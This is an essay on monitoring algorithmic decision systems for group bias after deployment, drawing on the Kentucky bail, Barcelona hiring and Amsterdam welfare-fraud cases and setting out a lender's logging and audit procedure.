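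A 2024 review of 21 articles, cited in *Man and machine*, found little evidence that algorithmic advice has a disparate impact by race or ethnicity, but reported that good studies are scarce. A lender therefore can't assume that its loan officers will undo a fair model or correct an unfair one, and has to measure what they do.

Measurements of decisions after deployment need to include where each decision was made. After Kentucky introduced risk assessments for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Narayanan quotes research that traced this to judges in mostly white rural counties, who became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

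Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and an urban county has 500 of each. With the new tool, rural judges release an extra 20% of defendants of each race, and urban judges an extra 5%. Across both counties, the release rate rises by 14.6 percentage points for white defendants and by 7.5 for Black ones, although no judge treats the two races differently. Testing the tool wouldn't reveal this gap, and neither would looking for prejudiced judges.

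### A hiring process without records

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a whole hiring process instead of the software alone. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. The agency's analysts turn each vacancy into filters and keywords, search the platform, review the results, and send the employer a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between September 2017 and September 2022.

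Overall, the results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were only 0.786 times as likely as men to be shortlisted. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit in either year would have been misleading about the other. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but didn't appear in the data at all, so no test on the agency's own candidates could detect a bias against them.

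Galdón-Clavell concludes that assessing only the model can be insufficient. The audit shows at least as clearly what goes wrong when nobody can assess the model. The vendor didn't disclose how its platform matches candidates or whether it had tested for bias. The agency kept no record of the analysts' keywords, the candidates missing from the search results, or the reasons for choosing a shortlist. So even with half a million entries, the audit couldn't establish whether the platform or the analysts caused the gap in mid-salary jobs. It couldn't rule out differences in qualifications either, because the data didn't include candidates' qualifications.

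### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam tested a fraud detection model thoroughly, tried it on real people, and then abandoned it. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant, and visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing the model, called Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with errors, and save €2.4 million a year.

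The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, to produce a risk score, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The inputs didn't include gender, nationality or age. A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, but still opposed the project. In March 2022, the council argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

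**The first test.** The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. Non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical part of a joint journalistic investigation, gives these figures for the original model:

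| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. But equal figures in that row wouldn't mean equal risk for honest applicants. In these data, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants didn't need investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would flag 28% of honest Dutch applicants and 37% of honest non-Dutch applicants.

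To repair the model, the city reweighted its training data, much as in the earlier lending example. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and more to those who hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The two groups' shares of wrongful flags became almost equal. However, the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap grew.

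Before the pilot, the city said in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also promised to monitor the model closely. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate if necessary, and a third would make the final decision.

In a pilot lasting several months in 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations rather than fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

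Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have meant fewer investigations, but Lighthouse doubts that it would as easily have fixed the reversed bias, which nobody has fully explained.

The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account of the model's performance is more convincing because it includes the underlying figures, although the city calculated them and couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

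Both accounts could be right about bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, to detect the gap reliably.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that the project had cost around €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

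A fair assessment of a model compares it with whatever would replace it. Amsterdam's decision to stop using Smart Check was reasonable while wrongful flags could send investigators to people's homes, but the city could have kept collecting evidence without consequences for applicants, as it did in the first test. Instead, it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The Pulitzer Center quotes a former Smart Check data scientist who called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own.

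Critics of model-level rules can fairly cite Amsterdam as proof that passing a test before release guarantees little. But the bias in the pilot was in the model's own flags, so the case doesn't show that models can't be unfair. The first test was also useful. Before the original model could affect anyone, the test showed that it wrongly flagged non-Western nationals almost twice as often. The city discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it wanted something to compare the model with.

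A rule that applied only to final decisions would have missed most of the harm, because someone who goes through a home visit and then gets her benefits counts as a success in the approval figures.

### A monitoring procedure

A lender could monitor its model and its loan officers together as follows:

1. Before release, the lender tells the developer what to predict and which groups to compare. The developer supplies the model, its accuracy, the distribution of each group's scores, and how well those scores match actual repayment in each group.
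2. For every application, the lender logs the model's version, the inputs, the score, the cut-off, the recommendation, the final decision, the branch, and the reason for any override. It adds repayment later and keeps group data separately.
3. Every month, it compares the groups at each step and over the whole process.
4. If a gap exceeds an agreed limit, whoever controls that step has to explain or fix it.
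5. After any fix, the lender tests the whole process again.

The exchange in the first step comes from Scantamburlo and colleagues. They want developers to provide distributions like the table of scores in the running example. A lender with that table can compare the ratios at different cut-offs before it refuses anyone.

The monthly comparison for the lender with the biased officers would look like this:

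| Step | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clears the applicant | 600 of 1,000 | 540 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Officer upholds the approval | 600 of 600 | 450 of 540 | 0.83 |
| Whole process | 600 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.75 |

When each step can only remove people, the ratios multiply, so the overall ratio is 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.75. Both steps pass the four-fifths guideline, but the whole process fails. A regulator that tested the model and the officers separately would have approved both. If officers can also approve people below the cut-off, multiplying the ratios no longer works, and the lender has to count those approvals separately.

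### Finding the cause of a new gap

The lender can use the log to work out who should act. It should also run a fixed set of test applicants through the model every month, so that it can tell changes in the model from changes in who applies.

| What the lender sees | Likely cause | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| The test applicants' scores have changed | A new version of the model | Developer |
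| The test applicants' scores are the same, but new applicants' scores show a wider gap | Different people are applying | Developer and lender |
| Scores are the same, but fewer people from B clear the cut-off | The lender moved the cut-off | Lender's managers |
| The gap appears after human review | Overrides | Lender's managers |
| People with the same score repay at different rates in each group | The score is no longer accurate for one group | Developer |

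Reopening the model is the right response to the first and last of these, and often to the second, but not to biased overrides. The developer could offset the officers' refusals by retraining the model to clear more people from B, but the officers would still review applicants from B more harshly.

The lender shouldn't ban overrides either, because some officers have information that isn't in the model's inputs. Narayanan cites a study in which 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently by using information it lacked. The lender could have a second officer review a sample of overrides with names and addresses hidden. It has a problem with its staff if the second officer would have approved most of the 90 refused applicants, but not if most of the files contain forged payslips.

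Frequent checks cause false alarms. A lender that tests one gap between groups every month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if it treats everyone alike. Testing at 0.4% cuts this to about 5%, but the lender needs about 75% more applicants to detect a real gap, so a small lender may have to combine several months of data. An alarm should therefore start an investigation rather than automatically count as a violation. This also suits a regulator that audits only firms with bad outcomes.

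A lender without group data can still look for suspicious patterns. The Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple risk-profiling algorithm from 2012 to 2023 that contributed to indirect discrimination in its checks on students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tests a tool that looks for such bias without demographic data by searching for clusters of similar people whom the algorithm treats differently from others. Someone then has to check whether a cluster corresponds to a protected group, so the tool can help auditors choose where to look but can't establish whether there is discrimination.

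### Developer or user?

When a vendor supplies the model, the vendor and its customer can blame each other. Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose whom they supply so that investigators can trace a problem to its source. Barcelona's experience suggests that developers need to disclose more than that, because the agency knew its supplier and still couldn't find out how candidates were matched.

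A workable rule would make the lender responsible for the whole process, since it decides whether to use the model. The developer would be responsible for the accuracy of the information it supplies, for telling lenders when the model changes, and for fixing defects in the score. If the developer refuses to provide what the lender needs for monitoring, the lender shouldn't be allowed to use the model to make loan decisions.

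The log can also help applicants whom the lender has already refused. If the woman who wanted a van was one of the 90, the log would show that the model cleared her and an officer overruled it, so the lender could find her and reconsider her application.
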